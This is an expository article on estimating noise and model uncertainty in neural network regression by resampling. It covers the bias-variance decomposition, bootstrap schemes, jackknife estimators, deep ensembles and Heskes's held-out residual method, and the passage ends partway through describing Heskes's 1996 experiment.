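# Estimating noise and model uncertainty in neural network predictions by resampling

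## Noise, model error and the bootstrap

Regression is the task of predicting a number from a set of measurements, such as the sale price of a house from its size and location, or the strength of a concrete sample from its recipe. A neural network learns to do this from examples that come with the right answer, but its predictions on new cases still have errors, for two reasons. First, houses with identical measurements sell for different prices, so no single prediction can be right for all of them. Second, the network learns the relation between measurements and price imperfectly because it has a limited set of examples. More data can reduce the error from imperfect learning but not the scatter in prices, so it is useful to know how large each is. To help estimate them, one can retrain the network on altered copies of its data and measure how much its predictions change, or examine its errors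 on examples kept out of training.

### The error at one input

Fix an input x, meaning one particular combination of measurements. The targets that can occur there have a mean, f(x), called the true mean, and any individual target y differs from it by some noise ε:

y = f(x) + ε

As Tibshirani and Wasserman (2015) point out in *Modeling Basics*, noise here is only a name for what remains after subtracting the mean, so it averages zero by construction. It includes anything the measurements leave out. If the data don't record the view from a house, for example, the view is part of the noise. The variance of ε at x is the noise variance. No predictor can have an expected squared error at x below this, because the true mean is the best possible prediction under squared error, as Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) show in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*.

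Now write ŷ(x) for the network's prediction. Heskes, in *Practical confidence and prediction intervals*, starts from the observation that its error has two parts:

y − ŷ(x) = [f(x) − ŷ(x)] + ε

To find the typical size of this error, we square it and average over everything random: the new target, the training data and the random choices made during training. Squaring gives ε², [f(x) − ŷ(x)]² and a cross term, 2ε[f(x) − ŷ(x)]. The cross term averages to zero if the noise in the new target is independent of the prediction, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, and ε averages to zero. This independence assumption holds when the new target had no influence on training.

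The bracket splits once more. Let m(x) be the average prediction at x over all the networks that fresh data sets and fresh training runs would produce. Then f(x) − ŷ(x) is the sum of f(x) − m(x), a fixed number called the bias, and m(x) − ŷ(x), which averages zero over retrainings. The cross term vanishes again, and what remains is

expected squared error at x = noise variance + bias² + model variance

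where the model variance is the variance of ŷ(x) over those retrainings. Geman and colleagues brought this decomposition to neural networks. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give it in the same form, with a noise variance that may change from input to input, and add that it belongs to squared error: classification has analogous ideas but no single identity of this kind.

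A simple way to predict the price of a house is to average the prices of the k most similar houses in the training data. Tibshirani and Wasserman show that if those houses are fixed and only their prices are random, the model variance is the noise variance divided by k. If the noise variance and k are both 4, the model variance is 1. If the four neighbours are also slightly better houses, and their true means average 1 unit above that of the house being priced, the bias is 1. The expected squared error is then the noise variance plus the model variance plus the squared bias, or 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Raising k would lower the model variance further, but it would bring in less similar houses and probably raise the bias. Network size involves a similar trade-off. According to Geman and colleagues, a small network is biased because it cannot represent the true relation, while a large one follows the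 quirks of its particular training set.

Adding the exact noise variance and model variance gives 5, not 6. The 5 is correct as the prediction-error variance, the variance of y − ŷ(x), but it leaves out the bias because a constant offset does not affect a variance. Retraining does not reveal the bias either, because the retrained predictions all scatter around the same wrong centre.

Independence fails when the same predictor, with k set to 1, predicts the price of a house already in the training data. The nearest neighbour is the house itself, so the prediction is its own recorded price and the error is zero however noisy prices are. The noise in the target is also the noise in the prediction, and the cross term cancels the other terms. Networks rarely copy their data so completely, but their errors on training examples also make the noise look too small. Related records can cause the same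 problem less visibly. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which amount to only 30 independent units if the aim is to predict for a new person.

### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A confidence interval around a prediction is meant to contain the true mean f(x), so its width depends on the distribution of the model error, f(x) − ŷ(x). A prediction interval is meant to contain a new target y, so it must also allow for the noise. Heskes treats the model error and the noise as independent, so their variances add and the prediction interval is always wider.

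If we ignore bias and assume normally distributed errors, the 95% confidence interval for the numbers above is the prediction plus or minus 1.96 × √1, or about 2.0. The 95% prediction interval is plus or minus 1.96 × √5, or about 4.4. With unlimited data and a model variance of zero, the confidence interval would shrink to a point, but the prediction interval would only narrow to plus or minus 3.9 or so.

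Restoring the bias of 1 without widening the intervals reduces the confidence interval's coverage more than the prediction interval's. The prediction interval now contains the new target about 93% of the time, a drop many users would not notice. The confidence interval contains the true mean only about 83% of the time, because a bias of 1 is large relative to the standard deviation of 1 used for that interval and small relative to the 2.2 used for the prediction interval. The confidence interval is also harder to check, because the true mean never appears in the data, whereas anyone can see whether a new target lands inside a prediction interval, as Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) note in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*.

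Heskes assumes that the bias is negligible compared with the model variance, but acknowledges that networks trained on limited data are biased and tend to flatten sharp peaks. Heskes argues that anyone who could calculate the bias should subtract it to get a better predictor. This explains why the bias left in a finished predictor is hard to estimate, but gives no reason to think it is small. Heskes accepts that the resulting confidence intervals are generally too narrow.

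### The law of total variance

Much of the recent literature reaches the same two variances from another direction, through a general identity of probability theory. For a random quantity Y and any other random quantity M,

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | M)] + Var(E[Y | M])

where E stands for an average and the bar means "given". In words, if a population falls into groups, its total variance is the average variance within the groups plus the variance of the group means.

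Here M is a network picked at random from several trained ones, each of which outputs a mean and a noise variance for the input x. Suppose there are two networks, equally likely to be picked. One gives a mean of 9 and a noise variance of 3, and the other gives a mean of 11 and a noise variance of 5. The average noise variance is 4 and the variance of the means is 1, so the total variance is 5.

Haußmann and colleagues label the average of the noise variances "aleatoric", from the Latin for dice, and the variance of the means "epistemic", from the Greek for knowledge. The labels are common, though how well they fit is disputed. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, use the same equation but call its terms the aleatoric and epistemic *estimates*. The extra word matters because they count bias as part of epistemic uncertainty, and the formula leaves bias out. Suppose the true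 mean in the example is 9 and the true noise variance is 4. The two networks are then off by 0 and 2, so their average squared distance from the true mean is 2. The expected squared error is therefore 6, but the formula gives 5. The formula is an exact identity, but it describes a mixture of the networks' outputs and does not compare those outputs with the truth.

### Why the same data give different networks

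Neural networks would have model variance even if the data set never changed, because training a network twice on the same examples generally gives two different networks, whereas fitting a straight line twice by least squares to the same points gives the same line. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each based on a few examples taken in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. The part of the model variance that comes from these choices is the seed variance, and the part that comes from which examples happened to be in the data is the data variance.

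Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, varied one source of randomness at a time and trained 100 copies of an image classifier for each. The sources included the starting weights, the order of the examples, the random cropping and flipping of images, and tiny rounding differences in the graphics software. All had nearly the same effect because training amplifies any difference, however small. When a single weight was changed by the smallest amount the computer could represent, two networks differed in accuracy by more than 10 percentage points after three passes through the data. Both ended near 90% accuracy, but as different networks.

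Language models behave in a similar way. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports repeated runs of a model with 300 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The final loss, a measure of prediction error, had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources acted independently, their variances would add, giving a standard deviation of about 0.0105. The observed 0.0082 is lower, which fits the idea that either source alone sets off most of the variation, but each estimate rests on five runs, too few to settle it.

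Those are changes in an average score, which hides most of the variation in individual predictions. In the image experiment, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points, yet any two of the networks gave different answers on roughly 10.7% of the test images. The quantity to estimate below is the error variance at a particular input, which is what matters for a patient, rather than the uncertainty of an average test score. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) tracks the predicted risk of the same individuals across repeated training runs, in simulated data and in a clinical data set, either resampling the training data or changing only the seed. The predictions varied more for neural networks than for logistic regression, a simpler model without hidden layers, and with resampled data the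 spread shrank as the training set grew.

### The bootstrap

Changing the seed takes only computing time. The data variance is harder to estimate, since its definition involves data sets that nobody has collected. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed treating the sample as if it were the population. A computer can then draw any number of new samples from it, and the variation among them serves as an estimate of the variation among real samples.

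The bootstrap gives each of the n available examples the same probability, 1/n, and draws n times with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. The resulting sample is called a bootstrap replicate. The procedure recalculates the quantity of interest on many replicates and measures the spread of the results. For a neural network, this means retraining on each replicate and recording the new prediction at x. The variance of those predictions estimates the model variance at x. The resampling can be done in different ways, and the choice affects what the spread includes.

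Efron's first example, a sample of zeros and ones, can be checked by hand. If 14 of 20 observations are ones, each draw is a one with probability 0.7, and the variance of the replicate averages is 0.7 × 0.3 / 20 = 0.0105, which is exactly the textbook estimate for a proportion. The bootstrap is more useful where there is no textbook formula. For the median, an older technique called the jackknife, which leaves out one observation at a time, gives the wrong variance even with unlimited data. Efron showed that the bootstrap gives the right variance in the limit of a large sample. It is less reliable for small samples. In 200 simulated samples of 13 observations each, the bootstrap estimate of the median's typical error averaged 1.01, close to the true 0.95, but its standard deviation across samples was 0.31. A bootstrap variance is itself an estimate, and drawing more replicates adds no information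 beyond the original data. The method also depends on the sample resembling the population and on its examples being independent draws from it.

Drawing with replacement has a useful side effect. The chance that one draw misses a given example is 1 − 1/n. All n draws are independent, so the chance that every one of them misses it is

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ

The chance that a bootstrap replicate of n examples leaves out a given example is (1 − 1/n)^n, which is 0.349 for 10 examples and 0.366 for 100. As n grows, its logarithm, n × log(1 − 1/n), approaches −1, so the chance approaches 1/e, or about 0.37. A replicate therefore leaves out around 37% of the original examples, called its out-of-bag points, and has duplicates of the others in their place.

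With 100 replicates, each example has about 37 networks that never trained on it. If the examples are independent, the noise in its target cannot have influenced those networks, so their errors on it meet the independence assumption without setting data aside.

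## Resampling the data and measuring the spread of predictions

Paass, in *Assessing and Improving Neural Network Predictions by the Bootstrap Algorithm*, applied Efron's bootstrap to a small neural network in the early 1990s, and the procedure has hardly changed since. Each replicate keeps every input together with its target, and each retrained network has the same architecture and settings as the original but new random starting weights. With B replicates, the predictions at an input x are ŷ₁(x) to ŷ_B(x), and their variance is the estimate of the model variance:

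s²(x) = Σ [ŷ_b(x) − ȳ(x)]² / (B − 1)

where ȳ(x) is the average of the B predictions. The same B networks serve for every input, so the training is the only large expense. Because each network starts from new random weights, s²(x) includes seed variance as well as data variance, and a later section separates the two.

We can check the bootstrap by hand with a predictor that ignores its inputs and always predicts the average of the training targets. If the targets are 2, 4, 6 and 8, it predicts 5, and a replicate such as 2, 2, 6, 8 changes the prediction to 4.5. One random draw from the four targets has a variance of (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. The average of four independent draws has a quarter of that variance, so the exact bootstrap variance is 1.25. The usual textbook estimate is 1.67, because it divides the squared deviations by 3 instead of 4 to correct for targets lying closer to their own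 average than to the true mean. The bootstrap doesn't make this correction, so its variance is (n − 1)/n times the textbook estimate, which is a quarter too small for four examples and negligibly too small for a thousand.

Paass tested the procedure on an artificial problem with eight yes-or-no inputs, which allow 256 combinations. The target was random, but its true mean at every input was known. Paass trained networks on 30 replicates of a 100-example data set and looked at the middle 80% of their predictions. This range contained the true mean at 77% of the inputs for networks with two hidden units and at 70% for networks with three or four. The predictions also varied more at inputs missing from the training set. With two hidden units, the middle half of the predictions spanned 0.29 on average at those inputs, compared with 0.13 at inputs in the training set.

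### How many replicates

More replicates cannot reduce the error that comes from having a single sample, but s²(x) also has a simulation error, because B replicates are only a few of the possible ones. This error shrinks as B grows. If the predictions at x are normally distributed across replicates, it gives s²(x) a relative standard error of

√(2 / (B − 1))

For normally distributed predictions, the relative standard error of the estimated variance is about 71% with 5 replicates, 29% with 25 and 10% with 200. With 5, the estimate has a 95% chance of falling between 0.12 and 2.8 times the value that unlimited replicates would give. Heavier tails increase the error, to about 16% at 200 replicates if the predictions follow a double-exponential distribution.

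Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five networks as a default for a deep ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random seeds. Five may be plenty for improving a prediction by averaging, but the variance of five predictions, s²(x), only roughly estimates the model variance at one input x. Averaging s²(x) over many test inputs helps, but less than the number of inputs suggests, because the same few networks produce all the predictions.

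The number of replicates needed, B, depends on how the interval is computed. If it is computed from the variance, its width depends on the variance's square root, so a 10% error in the variance changes the width by only about 5%, and 200 replicates are enough for most purposes. An interval read directly from the extreme predictions needs more, since only one or two of 30 predictions fall in the lowest 5%. Paass concluded that reliable intervals would take about ten times the 30 replicates used in the experiment.

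A stricter standard is to make the simulation error as small as the error that comes from the data. *Orthogonal Bootstrap* (Liu, Blanchet and colleagues, 2024) notes that the number of replicates this takes usually grows with the number of examples. For the average of n normally distributed targets, the relative data error in the estimated variance is about √(2/n), so matching it takes about n replicates. Training a million networks for a million examples is impractical, but few users need that precision.

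### What to resample

The table compares drawing input-target pairs with the main alternatives for making a new data set. Its last column gives the variance each scheme produces for the average of 2, 4, 6 and 8.

| Scheme | How it makes a new data set | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Draws n input-target pairs with replacement | Independent examples | 1.25 |
| Residuals | Keeps the inputs and adds a randomly drawn residual to each fitted value | A correct fitted relation and the same noise everywhere | 1.25 |
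| Wild | Keeps the inputs and multiplies each example's own residual by a random factor | A correct fitted relation and independent noise | 1.25 |
| Parametric | Keeps the inputs and simulates new targets from a fitted model | A correct fitted relation and noise distribution | 1.25 or 1.67, depending on the noise variance used |
| Dirichlet weights | Keeps all examples and gives each a random positive weight | Independent examples | 1.00 |
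| Subsamples | Draws fewer than n examples without replacement | Independent examples and a known rate at which variance falls with n | 1.67 after rescaling |
| Groups or blocks | Draws whole groups, or stretches of a time series | Independent groups, or dependence that fades over time | No groups here |

The schemes agree on this example apart from small-sample factors, but they differ more when noise varies from input to input. Suppose expensive houses have much noisier prices than cheap ones. The residual bootstrap shuffles the differences between recorded and fitted prices and adds them back, so a cheap house can receive an expensive one's error. Resampling pairs keeps each price with its house, and the wild bootstrap also keeps each error with its house. In the version of the wild bootstrap that Paass describes, the random factor has a mean of zero and leaves the second and third moments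 of the residual unchanged. The only two-valued factor that does this is −0.62 with probability 0.72 and 1.62 with probability 0.28. Paass adds that resampling pairs fails for some methods that predict by averaging nearby targets, while the wild bootstrap works for them.

*Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?* (El Karoui and Purdom, 2016) explains a further advantage of resampling input-target pairs in linear regression. This method requires no assumption about the shape of the relation between inputs and targets, whereas the residual bootstrap builds new targets as if the fitted relation were true. Resampling pairs also lets the inputs vary, as they would in a new sample. Schemes that keep the inputs fixed measure only the variation caused by noisy targets.

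Neural networks pose an additional problem for any scheme based on residuals. If a network has nearly memorised its training data, its residuals are close to zero, so the new targets are almost identical to the old ones and the retrained networks differ mainly because of their seeds. Using errors on examples the network has not seen avoids this problem, and the next section explains how to collect those errors.

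Dirichlet weights address a different problem, which is that an ordinary replicate leaves out some examples. A replicate gives each example a whole-number weight, the number of times it appears, and about 37% of these weights are zero. *Neural Bootstrapper* (Shin, Cho and colleagues, 2020) uses continuous Dirichlet weights instead. Drawing n numbers from an exponential distribution and dividing each by their average produces such weights. Training then multiplies each example's loss by its weight. Every example contributes, and the method has the same large-sample properties as the ordinary bootstrap. However, the continuous weights are about as uneven as the whole-number ones, and with either kind, a weighted average of n targets is as noisy as a plain average of about n/2.

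Subsampling avoids duplicates. *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression* (Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues, 2024) explains that a subsample has the right distribution but is smaller than the original dataset, while a bootstrap replicate is full-sized but has the wrong distribution. The variance across subsamples therefore needs a correction for size. For an average, this means multiplying it by m/(n − m), where m is the subsample size and n is the size of the full dataset. For example, the six possible pairs from 2, 4, 6 and 8 have averages of 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, with a variance of 1.67. Because m is half of n, the factor is 1, and the variance already equals the textbook estimate. The same factor is right for a network only if its model variance falls in proportion to 1/n, which is a guess unless someone has measured it.

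None of these corrections helps if the examples are not independent. In Baygin and colleagues' example of 600 brain-recording segments from 30 people, the bootstrap should draw 30 people with replacement and take all of each person's segments. If each person contributed 20 identical segments, drawing segments separately would underestimate the variance of an average by a factor of about 20. For time series, the usual equivalent is to draw blocks of consecutive observations long enough to contain most of the dependence.

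### The jackknife and the infinitesimal jackknife

The jackknife retrains n times, producing a prediction ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ without each example i, and estimates the variance as

(n − 1)/n × Σ [ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ − their average]²

For the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, the jackknife leaves out each value in turn, giving averages of 6, 5.33, 4.67 and 4. Their squared distances from the full average of 5 add up to 2.22, and three quarters of that, 1.67, is the estimated variance of the average. The formula adds up the squared changes without dividing by n because removing one example moves a prediction far less than drawing a new sample would. The plain jackknife is a bad choice for networks because random differences between training runs can easily exceed the effect of removing one example, and summing them adds roughly n times the seed variance to the estimate.

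Wager, Hastie and Efron (2013) show in *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests* how to avoid the extra retraining when bootstrap replicates already exist. They study bagging, which means training a model on each replicate and averaging the predictions. For each training example, they compare the average prediction of the models trained without it to the average of all the models, and put the differences into the jackknife formula. Averaging over many replicates reduces the seed noise.

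Their second estimator, the infinitesimal jackknife, reduces an example's weight very slightly instead of removing it. For a bagged predictor it takes a simple form,

Σ Cov(Nᵢ, ŷ)²

where Nᵢ is the number of times that example i appears in a replicate, ŷ is the prediction from that replicate, and the covariance runs over replicates. If predictions rise whenever a certain house appears more often, that house has a large influence and contributes a large term. For 2, 4, 6 and 8, the formula gives 1.25.

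Both estimators measure the variance of the bagged average, whereas s²(x) measures the variance of a single retrained network. The average usually varies less, so users should choose the estimate for the predictor they are using.

With a finite number of replicates, both estimators come out too high. Even an example with no influence at all will show some covariance by chance. The square of that chance covariance averages about v/B, where v is the variance of the predictions across replicates, and the formula adds up n such squares. Wager and colleagues therefore subtract the expected excess:

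corrected estimate = Σ Cov(Nᵢ, ŷ)² − (n/B) × v

For the jackknife, the correction subtracts e − 1 (about 1.7) times as much, because only about 37% of the replicates omit any one example and their average is noisier. The corrections reduce the number of replicates needed for n examples from order n^1.5 to order n. Ignoring constant factors, 1,000 examples would need 1,000 replicates instead of about 32,000. In one test with 500 replicates, the uncorrected jackknife estimate was about twice as large as it should have been, while the corrected infinitesimal jackknife was reasonably accurate.

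These numbers suit decision trees, which train quickly. With 1,000 examples and 200 networks, the correction would be five times v, probably more than the quantity being estimated. The estimate would then be a small difference between two large, noisy numbers. The method has a firmer basis for random forests, which average many randomised trees. *Asymptotic Theory for Random Forests* (2014) includes a proof that the infinitesimal jackknife can estimate their variance.

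Wager and colleagues also show how to read such estimates, using three forests trained to recognise spam from 57 features. The trees could choose among 5 features at every split in one forest, 19 in another and all 57 in the third. The forest with all 57 had large standard errors, which suggests that more data would change its predictions. The forest with 5 had standard errors almost entirely below 0.1, but its probabilities were often closer to 0.5 than those of the forest with 19, even when both reached the same decision. Wager and colleagues conclude that its main limitation was probably bias, so more data would not have made its predictions more decisive.

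### The cost in accuracy

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried bagging for their ensembles and found that it made the predictions worse. They suggest this happened because each replicate contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and networks do better with more data. They therefore trained every network on the full data set and relied on random seeds to make the networks differ.

The missing examples cannot be the whole explanation. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, adjusted for the share of distinct examples and still found no benefit from bootstrapping over simpler ensembles. Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, found that bagging reduced the accuracy of an ensemble of 110-layer networks from 79.3% to 77.1% when sorting photographs into 100 classes. On film reviews the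 loss was only 0.3 percentage points. On retinal scans accuracy fell from 91.1% to 89.4%, no better than the 89.5% of a single network trained on all the data.

This is a good reason not to use bagged networks for prediction, but it does not show that their spread is a bad estimate of model variance. One can use a network trained on all the data to make predictions and the bootstrap networks only to measure variance, though this requires extra training. The spread may still be somewhat too large, because the bootstrap networks were trained on fewer distinct examples than the network whose variance they are meant to estimate.

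Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, object that Nixon and colleagues used small ensembles, considered problems with little noise, and scored predictions one input at a time. An estimate of model variance is supposed to separate ignorance from noise, and only joint predictions over several inputs show the difference. Suppose one forecaster knows that a coin is fair, and another knows only that it has either two heads or two tails. Both give heads a probability of one half on the next toss. For ten heads in a row, the first gives a probability of 1 in 1,024 and the second gives one half.

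Dwaracherla and colleagues compared the joint predictions of three kinds of ensemble. In the first, the networks differed only in their random starting weights. The second added a different fixed random function, called a prior function, to each network before training, so that the networks would still disagree where there were no data. The third used both prior functions and bootstrapping. Prior functions improved the joint predictions considerably. Bootstrapping improved them further when the signal-to-noise ratio varied across inputs, but not significantly when the ratio was uniform and the prior functions were well tuned.

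Their analysis of linear regression explains the pattern. With random starting weights alone, every member of the ensemble reaches the same solution, so the spread is zero however little data there is. When each member instead receives its own random prior and its own random noise on the targets, with the variance of the true noise at each input, the spread matches the exact Bayesian answer. Without the target noise, the ensemble cannot represent that some directions in the data are better measured than others. This form of bootstrapping perturbs the targets but keeps every example, and it requires knowing the noise variance. The analysis therefore supports resampling in general more than it supports drawing input-target pairs.

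### When the data are few relative to the parameters

The classical proofs that the bootstrap works assume many more examples than parameters. El Karoui and Purdom studied linear regression when the number of coefficients, p, is a sizeable fraction of the number of examples, n. They simulated 500 examples with well-behaved inputs and noise, and checked the 95% confidence interval for a single coefficient. Of the two most common bootstrap schemes, one produced intervals that contained the true value too often, and the other produced intervals that contained it too rarely.

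The residual bootstrap gave intervals that were too narrow. A least-squares model with p coefficients and n data points fits a share p/n of the noise, so the variance of the residuals is only 1 − p/n times the variance of the noise. With p/n at 0.3, the intervals missed the true coefficient 10 to 15% of the time instead of 5%, and at 0.5 they missed it about 20% of the time.

Resampling pairs gave intervals that were too wide. With p/n at 0.3, the bootstrap variance was about 1.3 times the true variance. At 0.5, it was about three times the true variance, and the intervals were 80% too wide and almost always contained the true value. Much of the excess variance comes from duplicate examples in the replicates. When p is half of n, it is about 79% of the number of distinct examples in a replicate, and least squares becomes very unstable as that share approaches 100%. Once p/n exceeds 0.63,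 a typical replicate has fewer distinct examples than coefficients, so the fit has no unique solution. The jackknife also overestimates the variance, by a factor of 1/(1 − p/n), which is 2 when p is half of n. *Finite Sample Valid Inference via Calibrated Bootstrap* (2024) reports the same pattern in a simulation with p/n at 0.3, where intervals were too wide for pairs and too narrow for residuals.

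Repairs exist, but they depend on details of the problem. For least squares, dividing each residual by √(1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ measures how strongly example i's target value affects its own fitted value, gives the right variance. El Karoui and Purdom found that the corresponding correction for other loss functions did not help, but using rescaled leave-one-out errors did. They also adjusted the weights in the pairs bootstrap until the variance was correct. With p/n at 0.5, they had to multiply the random part of the weights by 0.92, and using 0.95 instead made the variance about 30% too large. Finding the right multiplier requires knowing the distribution of the inputs.

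Clarté and colleagues extended the analysis to regularised models, which penalise large coefficients, and to cases with more coefficients than examples. Resampling pairs, resampling residuals, subsampling and the jackknife all gave reliable variance estimates only when examples greatly outnumbered coefficients. With more coefficients than examples, the estimates were not consistent even with the best choice of regularisation.

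These results are a serious warning for neural networks, most of which now have more parameters than examples. But they don't provide correction factors for networks, because the formulas apply to linear and logistic models with idealised inputs, and the number of parameters in a network is a poor measure of how flexibly it fits. It is more useful to compare the results of resampling pairs with those of resampling residuals. Agreement is some reassurance, while a large gap suggests that neither should be trusted.

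Liang and Ma (2026), in *Diffusion Bootstrap for High-Dimensional Linear Models*, attempt a more general fix. They train a diffusion model, a type of generative model, on the observed input-target pairs and build each bootstrap data set from newly generated pairs, so it contains no duplicates. In simulations with 500 examples and independent inputs, the resulting variance was close to the correct one. Adding a little random noise to ordinary replicates left the variance too high, which suggests that the improvement comes from learning the distribution and not from removing exact duplicates. Generating residuals with a diffusion model also failed, because the fit had already absorbed part of the noise. Their proof covers least squares with normally distributed noise, and it is not yet known whether the approach works for neural networks.

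### Cheaper and provably valid versions

The most direct way to reduce computation is to use few replicates and widen the interval to compensate. Liu and colleagues describe one such method, the Cheap Bootstrap, which replaces the usual 1.96 in a 95% interval with the corresponding value from Student's t-distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of replicates. With ten replicates the interval is about 14% wider than a standard one, and with five about 31% wider. A single replicate is enough in principle, but the interval is then 6.5 times as wide.

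Liu and colleagues' method, the orthogonal bootstrap, avoids the widening. It splits the change in a result from one replicate to another into two parts. The first is a linear approximation, which adds up the separate effect of each example's weight. The infinitesimal jackknife gives the variance of this part by formula, so only the remainder requires replicates. The proof shows that if the result changes smoothly with the data, the remainder is so small that a fixed number of replicates is enough for a data set of any size. This condition is doubtful for network training, since Summers and Dinneen found that a tiny change to one network weight can lead to a different network. The method also needs the effect of each example, which for networks means using the influence-function approximations discussed in a later section.

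Shin and colleagues train a single network to imitate all the bootstrap networks. At every pass through the data, they draw new Dirichlet weights, apply them to the losses, and multiply the inputs of the network's last layer by the same weights, so the network learns how its predictions should change with the weights. After training, they can produce a new bootstrap prediction by drawing new weights and recomputing only the last layer. An image classifier produced 100 such predictions for a whole test set in 1.9 seconds. Groups of examples share a weight to keep the number of weights manageable. Shin and colleagues call these groups blocks, but the groups do not account for dependence between examples.

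In a curve-fitting test, the 95% confidence bands from this single network contained the true curve almost 95% of the time, about as often as bands from 1,000 separately trained networks. This is encouraging, but the test used a small network and a problem simple enough that training 1,000 networks was practical. The same comparison would be difficult on large problems, where the shortcut would be most useful.

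Starting each training run from the previous solution, called a warm start, could also save computation. Du, Barut and Jin (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification in CNN Through the Bootstrap of Convex Neural Networks*, warn against this for ordinary networks. Training would settle near the previous solution, so the new network would still reflect examples left out of its own replicate. They instead use a convex network, a restricted design whose training problem has no false minima, so each run can reach the best solution from any starting point. This makes warm starts safe and, in principle, removes seed variance.

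Convexity also allows Du and colleagues to prove that, with enough data, the bootstrap predictions spread around the fitted network in the same way that predictions from new samples would spread around the best network of this kind. This validates the estimate of model variance but does not address bias. A second theorem shows that the intervals are centred on the truth, but it makes the much stronger assumption that a small network of the right form can classify every case perfectly. The labels then contain no noise, so the guarantee does not extend to problems where noise and model error are mixed.

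## Estimating noise variance from held-out residuals

The spread of the bootstrap predictions estimates the model variance, but calculating a prediction interval also requires the noise variance. The noise cannot be observed directly, only as part of a residual, the difference between a recorded target and its prediction. If the target had no influence on the prediction and the bias is negligible, the average squared residual is the noise variance plus the model variance. Subtracting an estimate of the model variance should therefore leave the noise variance. Heskes turned this idea into a procedure for neural networks in 1996, and engineers still use versions of it.

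### Why training residuals are too small

Training residuals can underestimate the noise variance because each target pulls the prediction towards itself. For example, a predictor that always gives the average of its training targets has an average squared residual of 5 on the targets 2, 4, 6 and 8, while the usual unbiased estimate of the noise variance is 6.67.

Predicting each target from the average of the other three gives residuals of size 4, 1.33, 1.33 and 4, and their average square is 8.89. This exceeds the textbook estimate of 6.67 by 2.22, which is the variance of an average of three such targets (6.67 / 3). Subtracting this model variance from the average square therefore gives exactly the textbook estimate.

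In linear regression, one can correct the training residuals directly by dividing the sum of their squares by n − p instead of n, where p is the number of coefficients. Networks have no reliable equivalent, and *Constructing Prediction Intervals with Neural Networks* (2022) notes that working out their degrees of freedom is not straightforward. Heskes's test networks, for example, had 25 weights each and 50 training examples. If every weight had counted as fully as a coefficient in linear regression, the training residuals would have had half the variance of the noise. But Heskes stopped the training early, and Zapranis and Livanis point out in *Prediction Intervals for Neural Network Models* that this reduces the effective number of parameters. The right correction was therefore somewhere between none and a factor of two.

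A second network trained to predict the squared training residuals underestimates the noise variance. Dybowski and Roberts explain that a flexible curve tends to follow its data, so its residuals are too small and the prediction intervals are too short.

### Heskes's procedure

Heskes trains each network on its own bootstrap replicate and stops when the error on the out-of-bag points starts to rise. The final prediction, ȳ(x), is the average over all the networks. For each training example i, Heskes also averages the predictions of only those networks that did not train on it. Call this out-of-bag average ȳ₋ᵢ(xᵢ). The next step squares the residual and subtracts the model variance:

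dᵢ = [yᵢ − ȳ₋ᵢ(xᵢ)]² − s²(xᵢ)

If a house sold for 13 and the out-of-bag average is 10, the squared residual is 9. With a model variance of 1, dᵢ is 8. This is an estimate of the noise variance at xᵢ, but a very poor one, because a single squared residual varies enormously. For normally distributed residuals, its standard deviation is about 1.4 times its mean. The estimates need smoothing, and a new input has no recorded target at all, so Heskes fits a function v(x) to them by minimising

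Σ [ln v(xᵢ) + dᵢ / v(xᵢ)]

Apart from constants, this is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian likelihood. The logarithmic term penalises variances that are too large, and the fraction penalises variances that are too small for the residuals. If v is the same everywhere, setting the derivative to zero gives the average of the dᵢ as the best value. If v is a small network, it acts as a kind of local average. An exponential output unit keeps v positive.

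The prediction interval at a new input is then

ȳ(x) ± c × √[v(x) + s²(x)]

Heskes gives two ways to choose the multiplier c. The first is to take it from a table of Student's t-distribution, with as many degrees of freedom as there are networks. Dybowski and Roberts think the correct number of degrees of freedom for a network is unknown and that Heskes's technique needs further analysis. Heskes's second way is to choose c so that the desired share of the held-out residuals falls inside the intervals.

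The held-out residuals are not perfectly independent of training, because each network stops training where the error on its out-of-bag points is lowest. With 50 examples, each network has about 18 such points, and this choice makes their error slightly lower than it would be on fresh data. The effect is probably small, since the points influence only one choice per network. Training for a fixed number of passes would remove it.

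*Constructing Prediction Intervals with Neural Networks* describes a simpler version with a single noise variance for all inputs. It estimates this variance from the out-of-sample residuals of each replicate, then averages the estimates. The average squared residual of several networks equals the squared residual of their average prediction plus the spread of their predictions. For the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average squared residual is 10.0 for single out-of-bag predictions and 8.89 for the out-of-bag average. Estimating the noise variance from the squared residuals of single networks therefore requires subtracting this spread as well as the model variance.

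### The 1996 experiment

Heskes tested the procedure on an artificial problem with one input between −1 and 1. The training set had 50 points, few of them near zero. The noise variance rose from 0.005 at an input of −0.5 to 0.025 at 0.5. Heskes trained 25 networks with 8 hidden units each and gave the variance network a single hidden unit, because the residuals were too scattered to support anything more complex. For comparison, a simpler procedure estimated the noise from training residuals and ignored the model variance.

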